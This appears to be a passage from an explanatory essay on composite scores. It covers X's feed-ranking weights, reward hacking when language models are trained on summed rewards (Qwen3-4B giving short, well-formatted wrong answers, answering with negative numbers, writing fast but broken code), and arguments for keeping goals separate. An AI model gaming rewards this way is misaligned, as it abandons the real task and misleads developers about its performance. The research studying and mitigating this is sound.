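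Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. So the feed succeeded by the company's measure while showing users political tweets they wanted less than the ones they would have seen in date order. This fits the definition of mis-optimisation better than the Facebook case does, because the audit measured the goal that got worse by asking users directly. For tweets in general, though, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

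The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

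People's stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, at least for anyone who hopes a feed will expose users to both sides. Many tweets had tied scores, and when Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, readers saw much less hostile content and no more from their own side.

This third feed was an exploratory addition, and it was drawn from only about twenty tweets per person. The engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so few polite tweets from the other side may have been available. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

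The audit measured how people felt straight after reading a tweet, and the evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, found that changing the ranking did not significantly affect users' hostility towards their political opponents. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises a later experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X (formerly Twitter). Turning on the algorithmic feed seemed to make their political opinions more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The two findings are compatible, since people can change their opinions without becoming more hostile to those who disagree.

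### The weights X publishes

In August 2026, X published the code that runs its "For You" feed, including the actual weights. It held back some parts that people could use to game the system, according to Bell's Engadget report (2026). The August figures below come from Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The December figures are less certain because they come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a commentator who reads each new release with the help of a language model.

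| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, X gave a repost a weight of 1 and a reply or quote a weight of 5. The weight on a reply rose to 20 if the reader and the person who posted followed each other. X also gave a small weight to each second of expected viewing, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported a further shift towards predicted viewing time in October.

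The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Many people misread this, divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, reports would subtract 0.234 for every 0.5 that likes add, so a typical post loses less to reports than half of what it gains from likes.

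X evidently doesn't trust the weighted sum alone to produce a good feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the August code, describes several adjustments that follow it. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, with later posts keeping less, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75 per cent. The system can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around 15th place, and then it swaps out posts that are too similar to one another.

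X also has a way to respond to manipulation without changing a weight for everyone. It labels posts that fish for replies, and its code describes a rule that gives these posts no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was already active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

The weights change often, so anyone who wants to study or exploit them has to keep checking them. In 2023 a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 it had five times the weight. The weight on "not interested" changed four times between August and December. The weights are also only half of the calculation, and X did not supply the other half, its predictions for real users. It supplied synthetic data for running the code instead. An outsider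 can work out that copying a link has about 28 times the weight of a like, but not how often the predicted chance of a copied link decides which post someone sees first.

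## What happens when a language model is trained on a sum of rewards?

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once. For a maths problem, one program might check whether the final answer is correct, a second whether the response follows a required layout, and a third whether it stays within a length limit. Each of these signals is a reward channel. Developers usually add them up and train the model on the total, a composite score.

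### From several rewards to one update

A widely used training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same problem, often eight or sixteen, and the algorithm adds up the rewards for each one. It then compares each total with the rest of the group:

advantage = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it repeats this over thousands of problems. Once it has added the rewards together, it does not use their separate values again.

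Here is an invented group of four responses:

| Response | Correct | Format | Length | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, long and badly laid out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, short and well laid out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Another of the same kind | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong answer, short and badly laid out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The only correct response has a negative advantage, so this update makes the model less likely to write it again. A response that met all three criteria would have scored 3 and come first, but the model can learn from such responses only if it sometimes writes them.

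### Different responses with the same total

Suppose a model is rewarded for correctness, format and length. A response that is only correct has the rewards [1,0,0], and one that is only well formatted has [0,1,0]. Both add up to 1, so GRPO treats them alike. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that this can misdirect training even when every reward measures something useful. They call this problem aggregation-induced reward hacking.

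The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 maths problems. The rewards for accuracy and format were each either 0 or 1. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell steadily to 0 at 3,000. All three rewards had equal weight.

Format and length are much easier to learn than mathematics, so they improved first. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so format and length together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The responses became much shorter, and the profile [0,1,1], a wrong answer that is short and correctly formatted, soon dominated.

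It is hard to recover from this, because GRPO compares responses within a group, and the model can't learn to prefer correct responses from a group that has none. If the model solves 9 per cent of problems and all problems are equally hard, 47 per cent of groups of eight will contain no correct response. If it solves 26 per cent, about 9 per cent of groups will contain none.

The table shows average scores on three sets of competition-style maths problems after training. The last two rows are for methods that change the weights during training.

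| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| More weight on whatever is improving fastest | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

With fixed weights, the composite score rose by 29 points while accuracy fell by 18. A developer who compared the three training methods by composite score would reject the one with the best accuracy.

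These results come from single training runs, and some of the test sets are tiny, but the fall in accuracy is too large to dismiss. On the largest set, with 500 problems, accuracy dropped from 86.4 to 72.0 per cent, or 72 more failures. The gain from adaptive weights over the untrained model is less certain. It was only 0.2 points on those 500 problems, so nearly all of the 4.8-point average gain comes from the other two sets, which contain 113 different problems between them. The researchers tested 32 copies of each of those problems, but the model gave its most likely response every time, so the copies add little information.

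Summing rewards doesn't always reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, improved from only 8.5 to 15.9 per cent accuracy with the same fixed weights. In another test, the rewards were scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. Fixed weights raised all three, and adaptive weights added less than a point to their average.

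The problem did appear in a task where models had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. With fixed weights on the rewards, the Llama-3.1-8B model's citation score on one dataset rose from 38.9 to 71.7, while its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, the documents named the right answer, Rob Davies. The model cited the relevant document but wrote a fluent description of a government department without naming him.

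### Weights that change during training

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose recalculates the weights as training goes on. Each channel gets a priority, which is the product of three factors: how far it lags behind the other channels, how unstable it is, and how little progress it has made recently. With K channels, the weight on channel i is

wᵢ = K × priorityᵢ / sum of all priorities

Suppose accuracy averages 0.10, and format and length average 0.95 each. The overall mean is 0.67, so accuracy is 0.57 below it and the other two are 0.28 above it. With the settings from the maths experiment, the first factor alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the others about 0.2 each. A correct response that fails on format and length would then score about 2.6, while a wrong response that meets both would score about 0.4.

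The researchers also tried fixed weights of 1.5 on accuracy and 0.75 on each of the other two rewards. Accuracy reached only 45.9 per cent, still below the untrained model's. Under those weights, a correct response that earns neither of the other rewards, [1,0,0], scores 1.5, the same as a wrong response that earns both, [0,1,1], so the total reward still didn't favour the correct one.

Adaptive weighting gives more weight to whichever channel is lagging. In the maths task this was accuracy, which was also what the researchers cared about most. But the same rule would raise the weight of a trivial requirement if the model found it difficult. The method also scored about 25 points lower on format and length. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, which often reaches the 3,000-token limit before the model has closed the final section. That loss is acceptable if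 the goal is better maths, but not if other software has to process the output.

### Why the easy response can win

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how summing rewards can defeat the main goal even when training starts out well. The model has two yes-or-no rewards, which could be correctness and brevity, and three actions. One earns nothing. The easy action always earns the brevity reward and is occasionally correct by luck. The intended action is a serious attempt at the problem.

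Two numbers describe the situation. Compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and it is the same for the easy and the intended action. The success rate, ρ, is the chance that a serious attempt is correct when it does not earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

| Action | Both | Correct only | Brief only | Neither | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
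| Easy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Intended | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The intended action is correct 91 per cent of the time and the easy one 10 per cent, yet the easy one earns more. The difference is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

It comes entirely from serious attempts that fail, because attempts at brevity never fail. If correctness should get nine tenths of the credit and brevity one tenth, the easy action is worth 0.19 and the intended action 0.83.

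According to the theorem, training with GRPO drives the probability of the easy action towards 1, whatever the starting probabilities. In one calculation, the model began with a 45 per cent chance of taking the intended action and a 5 per cent chance of taking the easy one. The intended action became more likely at first, as the probability of the useless third action fell towards zero. The easy action then overtook it and passed 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates.

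The proof holds for any rule that treats the two rewards symmetrically, never lowers the total when a reward is added, and gives a higher total for one reward than for none. Both η and ρ must be below 1. The proof uses the average update at each step, leaving out the random variation of real training, and covers a single prompt with three fixed actions.

The theorem's most important simplification is that the actions are fixed. Real models can get better at a task during training, which would raise ρ, or learn to be both brief and correct. A response that was reliably both would earn 2, more than anything in the table, but the model in the theorem cannot discover one. The theorem therefore shows what happens when the easy reward is more reliable and stays that way. Experiments are needed to show whether real training looks like this.

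In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems, with responses limited to 512 tokens. Responses earned the brevity reward if they used fewer than 200. They measured pass@4, the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
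| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Gated rule | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The model trained on the sum of rewards had stopped working out its answers. A smaller model in the same experiment, asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, wrote only 1, when the correct answer is 4. Giving the larger model four attempts improved very little on its single-attempt result, in which 20.7 per cent of responses were correct and brief. It was probably making much the same guess each time.

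It still did better than the untrained model, whose average of 497 tokens suggests that it often ran out of space. But it did much worse than the model trained on correctness alone, which solved almost three times as many problems.

A second test added a deliberately faulty reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5 per cent of the right answers were negative. Training on the sum made the same model answer with a negative number every time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041, below the untrained model's score. In programming tasks, a reward for speed produced fast programs that didn't work. The researchers chose these extra rewards to provoke the failure, and their models had at most 30 billion parameters. The experiments therefore show that the failure can be severe, but not how often it occurs when commercial models are trained.

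### Why a smaller weight may not help

In the worked example, a small change to the weights would make the intended action earn more than the easy one. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of w, the intended action earns 0.91 + 0.1w and the easy one earns 0.1 + w, so the intended action wins whenever w is below 0.9. In general, w has to be below the success rate, so a problem that the model solves a fifth of the time needs a brevity weight below 0.2.

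GRPO makes hard problems harder still, because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, but two of them are brief. Those two have a total of w and the rest have 0. The mean is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so the advantage of a brief response is

(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

The weight w cancels out, so brevity gets the same push whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. When Li and colleagues ran calculations with no compatibility and a success rate of 0.2 or less, the easy action won at every weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the weight on correctness. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that works for most of them can still fail on the hardest.

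In their experiments, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616 when trained on a reward weighted 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version fell to 0.040. When the extra reward was for brevity instead, the same weights failed at both sizes. They also tried one form of training with a constraint on the extra reward, which failed too.

Rewarding only responses that were both correct and brief didn't work either, and pass@4 was 0.219. Under that rule a long, correct solution gets no reward, so a lucky guess may be the only response in the group that gets one.

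### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues propose choosing one channel as the anchor and giving credit for the others only when a response satisfies it. With correctness as the anchor, in the setting they used, a wrong response earns 0, a correct one earns 0.5, and a correct and brief one earns 1. In the worked example, the easy action now has an expected reward of 0.10, and the intended one has 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. They prove that GRPO then converges on the intended action from any starting point, as long as serious attempts sometimes succeed.

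The gated rule raised pass@4 from 0.220 to 0.581, as the table shows. This is about five points lower than with training on correctness alone, but the responses were 44 per cent shorter. With the faulty reward for negative answers, pass@4 was 0.632, almost the same as without it.

To choose the anchor, the method trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then picks the reward whose copy drifted least from the original. The idea is that a reward with a shortcut pulls the model towards behaviour that the original almost never showed.

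The result depends on which model writes the text used to measure drift. The method uses text written by the trained copy and measures how unlikely that text is under the original model. For Qwen3-4B, this drift was 4.18 per token for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. With text written by the original model, the figures are 0.15 and 0.68, and the method would have picked brevity. The original almost never writes nine-token guesses, so its text is a poor measure of how far the copy has moved towards them.

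The method picked correctness in every experiment, but developers of a maths model already know that correctness comes first. Where priorities are unclear, low drift may be misleading. If the original model already satisfies a reward almost every time, training on that reward will barely change it, so a minor formatting rule could become the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what people want. It seems safer for developers to choose the anchor themselves when they can, and to use the drift test as a warning about the other channels.

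The gate also needs a single main goal. It offers no answer when two goals matter equally and neither should wait for the other.

### Does it help to normalise each channel?

Researchers disagree about a simpler remedy, which is to standardise each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = (r₁ − mean₁) / sd₁ + (r₂ − mean₂) / sd₂ + …

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) recommends normalising each reward because plain GRPO mostly follows the reward that varies most, which has the largest effective weight. The researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under plain GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it scored 0.99 for readability by writing simple English instead of Japanese. With normalisation, readability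 rose slightly to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66.

The difference was even clearer in translation into Chinese. After training with plain GRPO, 69 per cent of the outputs were in languages other than Chinese, compared with 15 per cent before training and 6 per cent with normalisation. But when the researchers penalised outputs in the wrong language, the figure fell to about 1 per cent even under plain GRPO. Most of the problem came from a readability score that didn't check the language, and fixing that score worked at least as well as normalising the rewards.

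*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same formula for a different reason. Suppose the model writes two responses, there are two yes-or-no rewards, and the first response earns neither. Plain GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. If each reward is normalised first, the advantages double to −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response earns both, so that response is reinforced more strongly. GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch of problems to keep training stable.

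The researchers, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, tested GDPO on maths with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4 per cent after GDPO and 23.1 per cent after plain GRPO. It had scored 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO kept nearly all its accuracy while cutting the share of overlong responses from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent. Qwen3-4B lost accuracy with both methods, falling from 63.7 per cent to 56.9 with GDPO and to 54.6 with GRPO.

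Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO in their brevity experiment, and it collapsed like the plain sum, with a pass@4 of 0.217. To see why it can fail, suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is correct and long, and the other seven are wrong and brief. The correct response gets +2.65 for being the only correct one and −2.65 for being the only long one. These scores cancel exactly, as do the smaller scores of the other seven, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains a correct solution.

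The three sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Ichihara and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Translation | Maths, code and tool use | Maths and code |
| Competing reward in the main example | Readability | At most 4,000 tokens | Fewer than 200 tokens |
| Problem with plain GRPO | One reward varies more | Different results get the same advantage | One reward is easier to earn |
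| Effect of normalising | Both scores rise slightly | Usually better than plain GRPO | Collapse |

Correctness and brevity were much less compatible in Li and colleagues' setting than in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens, enough to solve many problems, while the 200 tokens in Li and colleagues' setting were often too few. Before any training, 89 per cent of Qwen3-4B's responses to one set of standard maths problems were within the 4,000-token limit. Under the 200-token limit, only 12 per cent of responses were both correct and brief, even after training on correctness alone.

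The theory is consistent with this. The theorem about summed rewards doesn't cover MO-GRPO, as noted in an appendix to the same paper. In the paper's calculations, with a success rate of 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO can keep taking the intended action once compatibility exceeds about 0.18, if it starts close enough to that action. At a compatibility of 0.2, plain GRPO still ends with the easy action. The threshold rises to 0.49 when the success rate is 0.8, so normalisation offers less protection on harder tasks. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by varying only the length limit.

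Independent results suggest that GDPO is a partial remedy. Yuan and colleagues ran it with fixed weights in their own maths experiment and got 52.5 per cent accuracy, far better than the 37.5 per cent from plain GRPO but still below the 55.9 per cent before training. Their run with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, reached 54.3 per cent with the same weights, so the damage depends on the training algorithm as well as on the sum.

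The two camps agree more than their headline results suggest. Liu and colleagues report that GDPO, like plain GRPO, maximised the length reward within about 100 steps and lost some accuracy. Cutting the weight on length to 0.5 made little difference, so they tried giving the length reward only to correct responses, an idea from earlier work. This change raised the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its score before training. It also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

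Normalisation is a sensible default when rewards come on different scales, because it removes an accidental imbalance, but it doesn't account for how much each goal matters. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal treatment can be wrong when one goal, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style. A reward that the model can earn without doing the task probably needs to be gated or repaired.

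### Mixing policies instead of rewards

A proposal from July 2026 avoids adding the rewards together during training. A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its next token. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns what failure on any of the rewards looks like. Whenever the model writes a token, their system, PRISM, combines the policies' scores for each candidate:

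score = α₁ × score₁ + α₂ × score₂ + … − γ × negative score

The sum of the positive weights, minus γ, must equal 1. In one test, the researchers gave one policy a weight of 0.55 and two others 0.25 each, and subtracted 0.05 times the negative policy. All the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix, so the system doesn't need to store a full model for each. Computation still grows with the number of rewards, because the system runs every policy for every token.

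The main advantage of training a separate policy for each goal is that a developer can change the balance between goals without retraining. In tests where models had to call software tools, giving more weight to the correctness policy produced the most correct calls, and giving more weight to the format policy produced the best formatting. With a summed reward, the developer has to choose the weights before training and retrain if the result is unsatisfactory.

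Liang and colleagues also report better performance. On difficult science questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with their method gave a correct and properly formatted response 28.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.6 per cent with the best competing method. Much of the gain came from formatting, which rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy rose from 31 to 33 per cent. On Qwen2.5-3B, a stronger model, the overall score was only 0.6 points higher.

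The paper gives a lead of 8.0 points for a third model, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. That model's three scores on the difficult questions average 47.6, not the 58.45 in the results table. With 47.6, the lead shrinks to about 2.6 points.

PRISM still needs weights, but it applies them when the model writes rather than in the training rewards, so a person can see their effect and change them. Its experiments did not include a reward that the model could easily earn by giving up on the task, which is the sort of shortcut that defeated the summed rewards. A policy trained only for brevity may learn to write nine-token guesses, and adding its preferences to those of a policy trained to solve math problems correctly could still spoil the result. The negative policy might prevent this, since it is meant to suppress responses that fail on any reward.

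## Is it better to keep goals separate?

As PRISM's mixing weights show, keeping goals separate usually only postpones combining them. The purchasing company can list safety and emissions in different columns, but it eventually has to weigh them together to choose a supplier. Whether to keep them separate until then depends on what the company gains and loses by waiting.

### What a total conceals

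The most common complaint about a sum is that it hides a bad result on one goal. This complaint is strongest when the decision is based on the total alone and one goal has a minimum that must be met however good the other results are. If the company prints both columns beside the composite, a manager can see supplier A's 30 for emissions. A bad result on one goal can also be acceptable if another is good enough, as few buyers mind a slow supplier that is cheap enough.

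A single component can hide failures too. Manheim points out that separate figures can expose Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once groups are combined. Here are injuries per million hours at two invented suppliers:

| | Foundry | Office | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with 80% of its hours in the foundry | 10 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Y, with 20% of its hours in the foundry | 12 | 2 | 4.0 |

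X is safer for both kinds of worker but looks twice as dangerous overall. Manheim cites a real case in education, where areas with worse overall results served every group of pupils better. So separating safety from emissions may not be enough, and if the objection is that combined figures hide such differences, there is no obvious point at which to stop splitting them. A company that split every figure until no differences were hidden would be left with the raw accident reports.

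A total also makes changes hard to trace. If a supplier's composite rises from 60 to 62, its safety score may have gained 4 points, or it may have gained 34 while emissions lost 30. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that an AI system with one reward can explain a decision only by reporting the situation it perceived and that its action had the highest predicted reward. A system with a separate estimate for each goal can show which trade-off it made and what a different trade-off would have led to.

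In the supplier example, though, the company can solve the problem by keeping the component scores on record while still ordering by the total. Yuan and colleagues logged each reward separately, even though the training algorithm used only the sum, so they could see accuracy collapse while the sum rose. This is a good reason to record goals separately, but a weaker reason to optimise them separately.

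### Who chooses the weights

Choosing weights is also a value judgment, often a hidden one. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to balance travel time and energy use against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. The engineers who set that balance are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for how people use the car. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that people other than the engineers should choose the balance, after the system has shown them the available trade-offs.

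It is hard to dispute that engineers lack this authority, but less clear that separate numbers help. A manager who looks at two columns and picks supplier A has also traded emissions for safety, at a rate nobody wrote down. If the weight is published, anyone can read it and object. The complaint applies to any weight that nobody authorised or whose effects nobody can see, whether it is implied by a manager's hunch or, like the 2.5 injuries per tonne of carbon dioxide, came from the range of suppliers in the table.

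The case for keeping goals separate is strongest when the weights are only implicit. Standard training from human feedback turns people's comparisons of responses into a single learned reward, which can conflate distinct criteria, according to *LEMUR* (2026), a proposal for learning a separate reward for each objective. Nobody set the weights on those criteria, so there are no stated weights to publish or dispute.

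Separate estimates have another use that a published formula can't match. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. A system that tracks these goals separately, and knows how uncertain it is about the right balance, could recognise the trade-off as new and ask a person or shut down. A fixed sum would produce an answer as usual. (If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act anyway and people can only review the decision afterwards.)

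### Why supplier B can never win

Supplier B, with 58 on both components, came last when safety and emissions had equal weights. No other weights would have helped. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on low emissions. The composites are

A = 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

B = 58w + 58(1 − w) = 58

C = 30w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 60w

B beats A only if 30 + 60w is less than 58, which means w must be below 0.467. B beats C only if 90 − 60w is less than 58, which means w must be above 0.533. No value of w meets both conditions, so B loses under every weighting.

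B is still Pareto-optimal, because no other supplier does at least as well on both goals. But A and C average 60 on each component, so their average composite score is 60 whatever the weights. The better of the two therefore always scores at least 60, which is more than B scores. If B had 61 on both components, it would win for any w between about 0.483 and 0.517.

Maximizing a sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal option, because an option that was at least as good on every goal and better on at least one would have a higher total. But changing the weights won't necessarily reach every Pareto-optimal option. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that this requires convexity assumptions, which roughly mean that the set of available results has no dents. B sits in a dent between A and C.

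If the company can split the order, buying half from A and half from C gives it an average score of 60 on each goal, which is better than B on both. The average is the right measure for carbon dioxide, because the climate responds to total emissions. But safe conditions at A do not protect the workers at C. Not choosing B is therefore a loss only if the company has to choose one supplier, or if it cares more about the worst workplace than the average one.

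Even then, the proof doesn't rule out using a single number. The geometric mean ranks B first, and so does a score equal to the lower of the two components, which gives B 58 and the others 30. A weighted sum can also rank B first if the company rescales the components nonlinearly before adding them. Suppose the company cares most about avoiding very poor results, and converts a score of 30 to 0, 58 to 80 and 90 to 100. Adding the converted scores gives A and C 100 each and B 160.

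*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends linear sums partly on the grounds that they are easy to interpret and compute with, and that designers can make the components as nonlinear as they like, an argument it credits to Ng and Russell's work in 2000. That is a fair answer to the proof, but the usual scaling methods, min-max scaling and standardisation, are both linear, so a builder who uses them will not change B's relative position.

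### One lever for two targets

Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, argued in the 1950s that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets, because each target acts as an equation and each instrument as an unknown. Suppose the company wants its suppliers to gain 10 points on safety and 10 on emissions, and its only instrument is a bonus that adds 2 safety points and 1 emissions point per unit. Five units reach the safety target but leave emissions 5 points short, while ten units reach the emissions target but overshoot the safety target by 10.

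Now add a carbon charge that brings 3 emissions points per unit and doesn't affect safety. With x units of bonus and y of the charge,

2x = 10 and x + 3y = 10

so x = 5 and y ≈ 1.67, and the company reaches both targets exactly. If the charge had also worked in the proportion 2 to 1, it would have added nothing, which is why the instruments have to be independent.

Tinbergen's rule applies when targets must be hit exactly. If the company is happy to exceed the safety target, ten units of bonus are enough, at a higher cost. The rule is also about the number of levers rather than the number of scores. A company that pays suppliers for composite points and sets the weights itself already has two levers, because the pay rate multiplied by each weight gives a separate price for each component. It loses one if it has to accept someone else's weights, as when it ties bonuses to an agency's ESG rating.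 One planner with a single overall objective could still set both levers. So the rule supports using separate levers, such as the ESG screen and carbon weighting that avoided most green dilution, but it doesn't show that anyone needs separate scores.

### The trade-offs inside any consistent choice

Defenders of a single objective reply that separation can't avoid trade-offs, because any consistent set of choices contains them. The classic support is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four assumptions about preferences, which cover lotteries as well as certain outcomes:

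- **Completeness:** of any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some odds of getting A rather than C are exactly as good as B for certain.

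A company whose preferences satisfy all four conditions acts as if it were maximising the average value of one number, called utility. It therefore trades injuries for emissions at some rate, even if it finds the idea distasteful and has never calculated that rate.

The theorem doesn't require utility to be a weighted sum of the components; it could equally be their geometric mean. Justifying addition takes another theorem, which John Harsanyi published in 1955 about groups of people. As Skalse and Abate (2024) summarise it in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, if each person's preferences fit a utility function, the group's preferences do too, and any two lotteries with equal expected utility for every person are equally good for the group, then the group's utility must be a linear combination of the individual ones. If each goal takes the place of a person, this looks like a proof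 that composites should be sums.

The third assumption is the questionable one. Suppose one gamble gives a company an even chance of meeting only its safety goal or only its emissions goal, and another gives it an even chance of meeting both or neither. Each goal has a 50 per cent chance of being met under either gamble, so Harsanyi's assumption makes the gambles equally good. But a company that especially wants to avoid missing both goals would prefer the first gamble, and that preference isn't obviously mistaken. Harsanyi's theorem also adds utilities, which need not resemble min-max scores, and it doesn't supply the weights.

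Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that encoding a goal as a reward function means rejecting the possibility that some values, perhaps happiness and justice, are incomparable. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the company were indifferent between A and C, one more safety point for A should make it prefer A. If it still can't decide, it has no exchange rate between the two goals, and scores in two columns describe its view more accurately than a single score.

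The buyer must still choose a supplier. The theorems refute the claim that separating goals avoids trade-offs, but they give no reason not to examine a trade-off before making it.

### What separation costs

Averaging also reduces the effect of measurement error, because independent errors partly cancel. With separate tests, each one adds another chance of failing by mistake. If a supplier meets ten standards, and each noisy measurement has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing it, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But averaging out errors is most useful when the measures are of the same thing. Averaging an injury count with an emissions reading gives a steadier total but doesn't measure injuries any more accurately. A company would do better to average three estimates of its injury rate and keep the result separate from emissions.

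A long list of separate scores also rules out very few options. If 100 suppliers have two unrelated scores each, only about five of them, on average, will be Pareto-optimal. With ten unrelated scores, more than 90 will be, because hardly any supplier beats another on all ten. Someone then has to choose among them, possibly a junior buyer whom nobody asked to set the company's priorities, and another buyer may well choose differently.

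The list also lets those being judged choose which scores to cite. A supplier with ten unrelated scores has less than a one in a thousand chance of being in the worse half on all of them, so nearly every supplier could truthfully advertise being better than most at something. Manheim describes a similar problem inside organisations, where managers who can apply metrics selectively may use them to justify promotions they decided on for other reasons. A formula prevents this only if it is fixed in advance. The Better Life Index has adjustable weights, so any of 19 countries could come first.

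Separating goals does not stop gaming either. Manheim notes that each additional measure is another one the evaluator must protect from gaming, and that testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they can cheat on all the tests. Combining measures that demand different behaviour can make gaming harder, much as averaging scores from raters with unrelated biases does. But a complicated formula can also make it harder for its designers to see how people will exploit it.

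Another problem with optimising each goal separately is that the results may not combine sensibly afterwards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and takes the best path past the blue cheese to the big one. In another situation, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, which lies on the other side. Averaging the two paths could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals before planning would collect all three.

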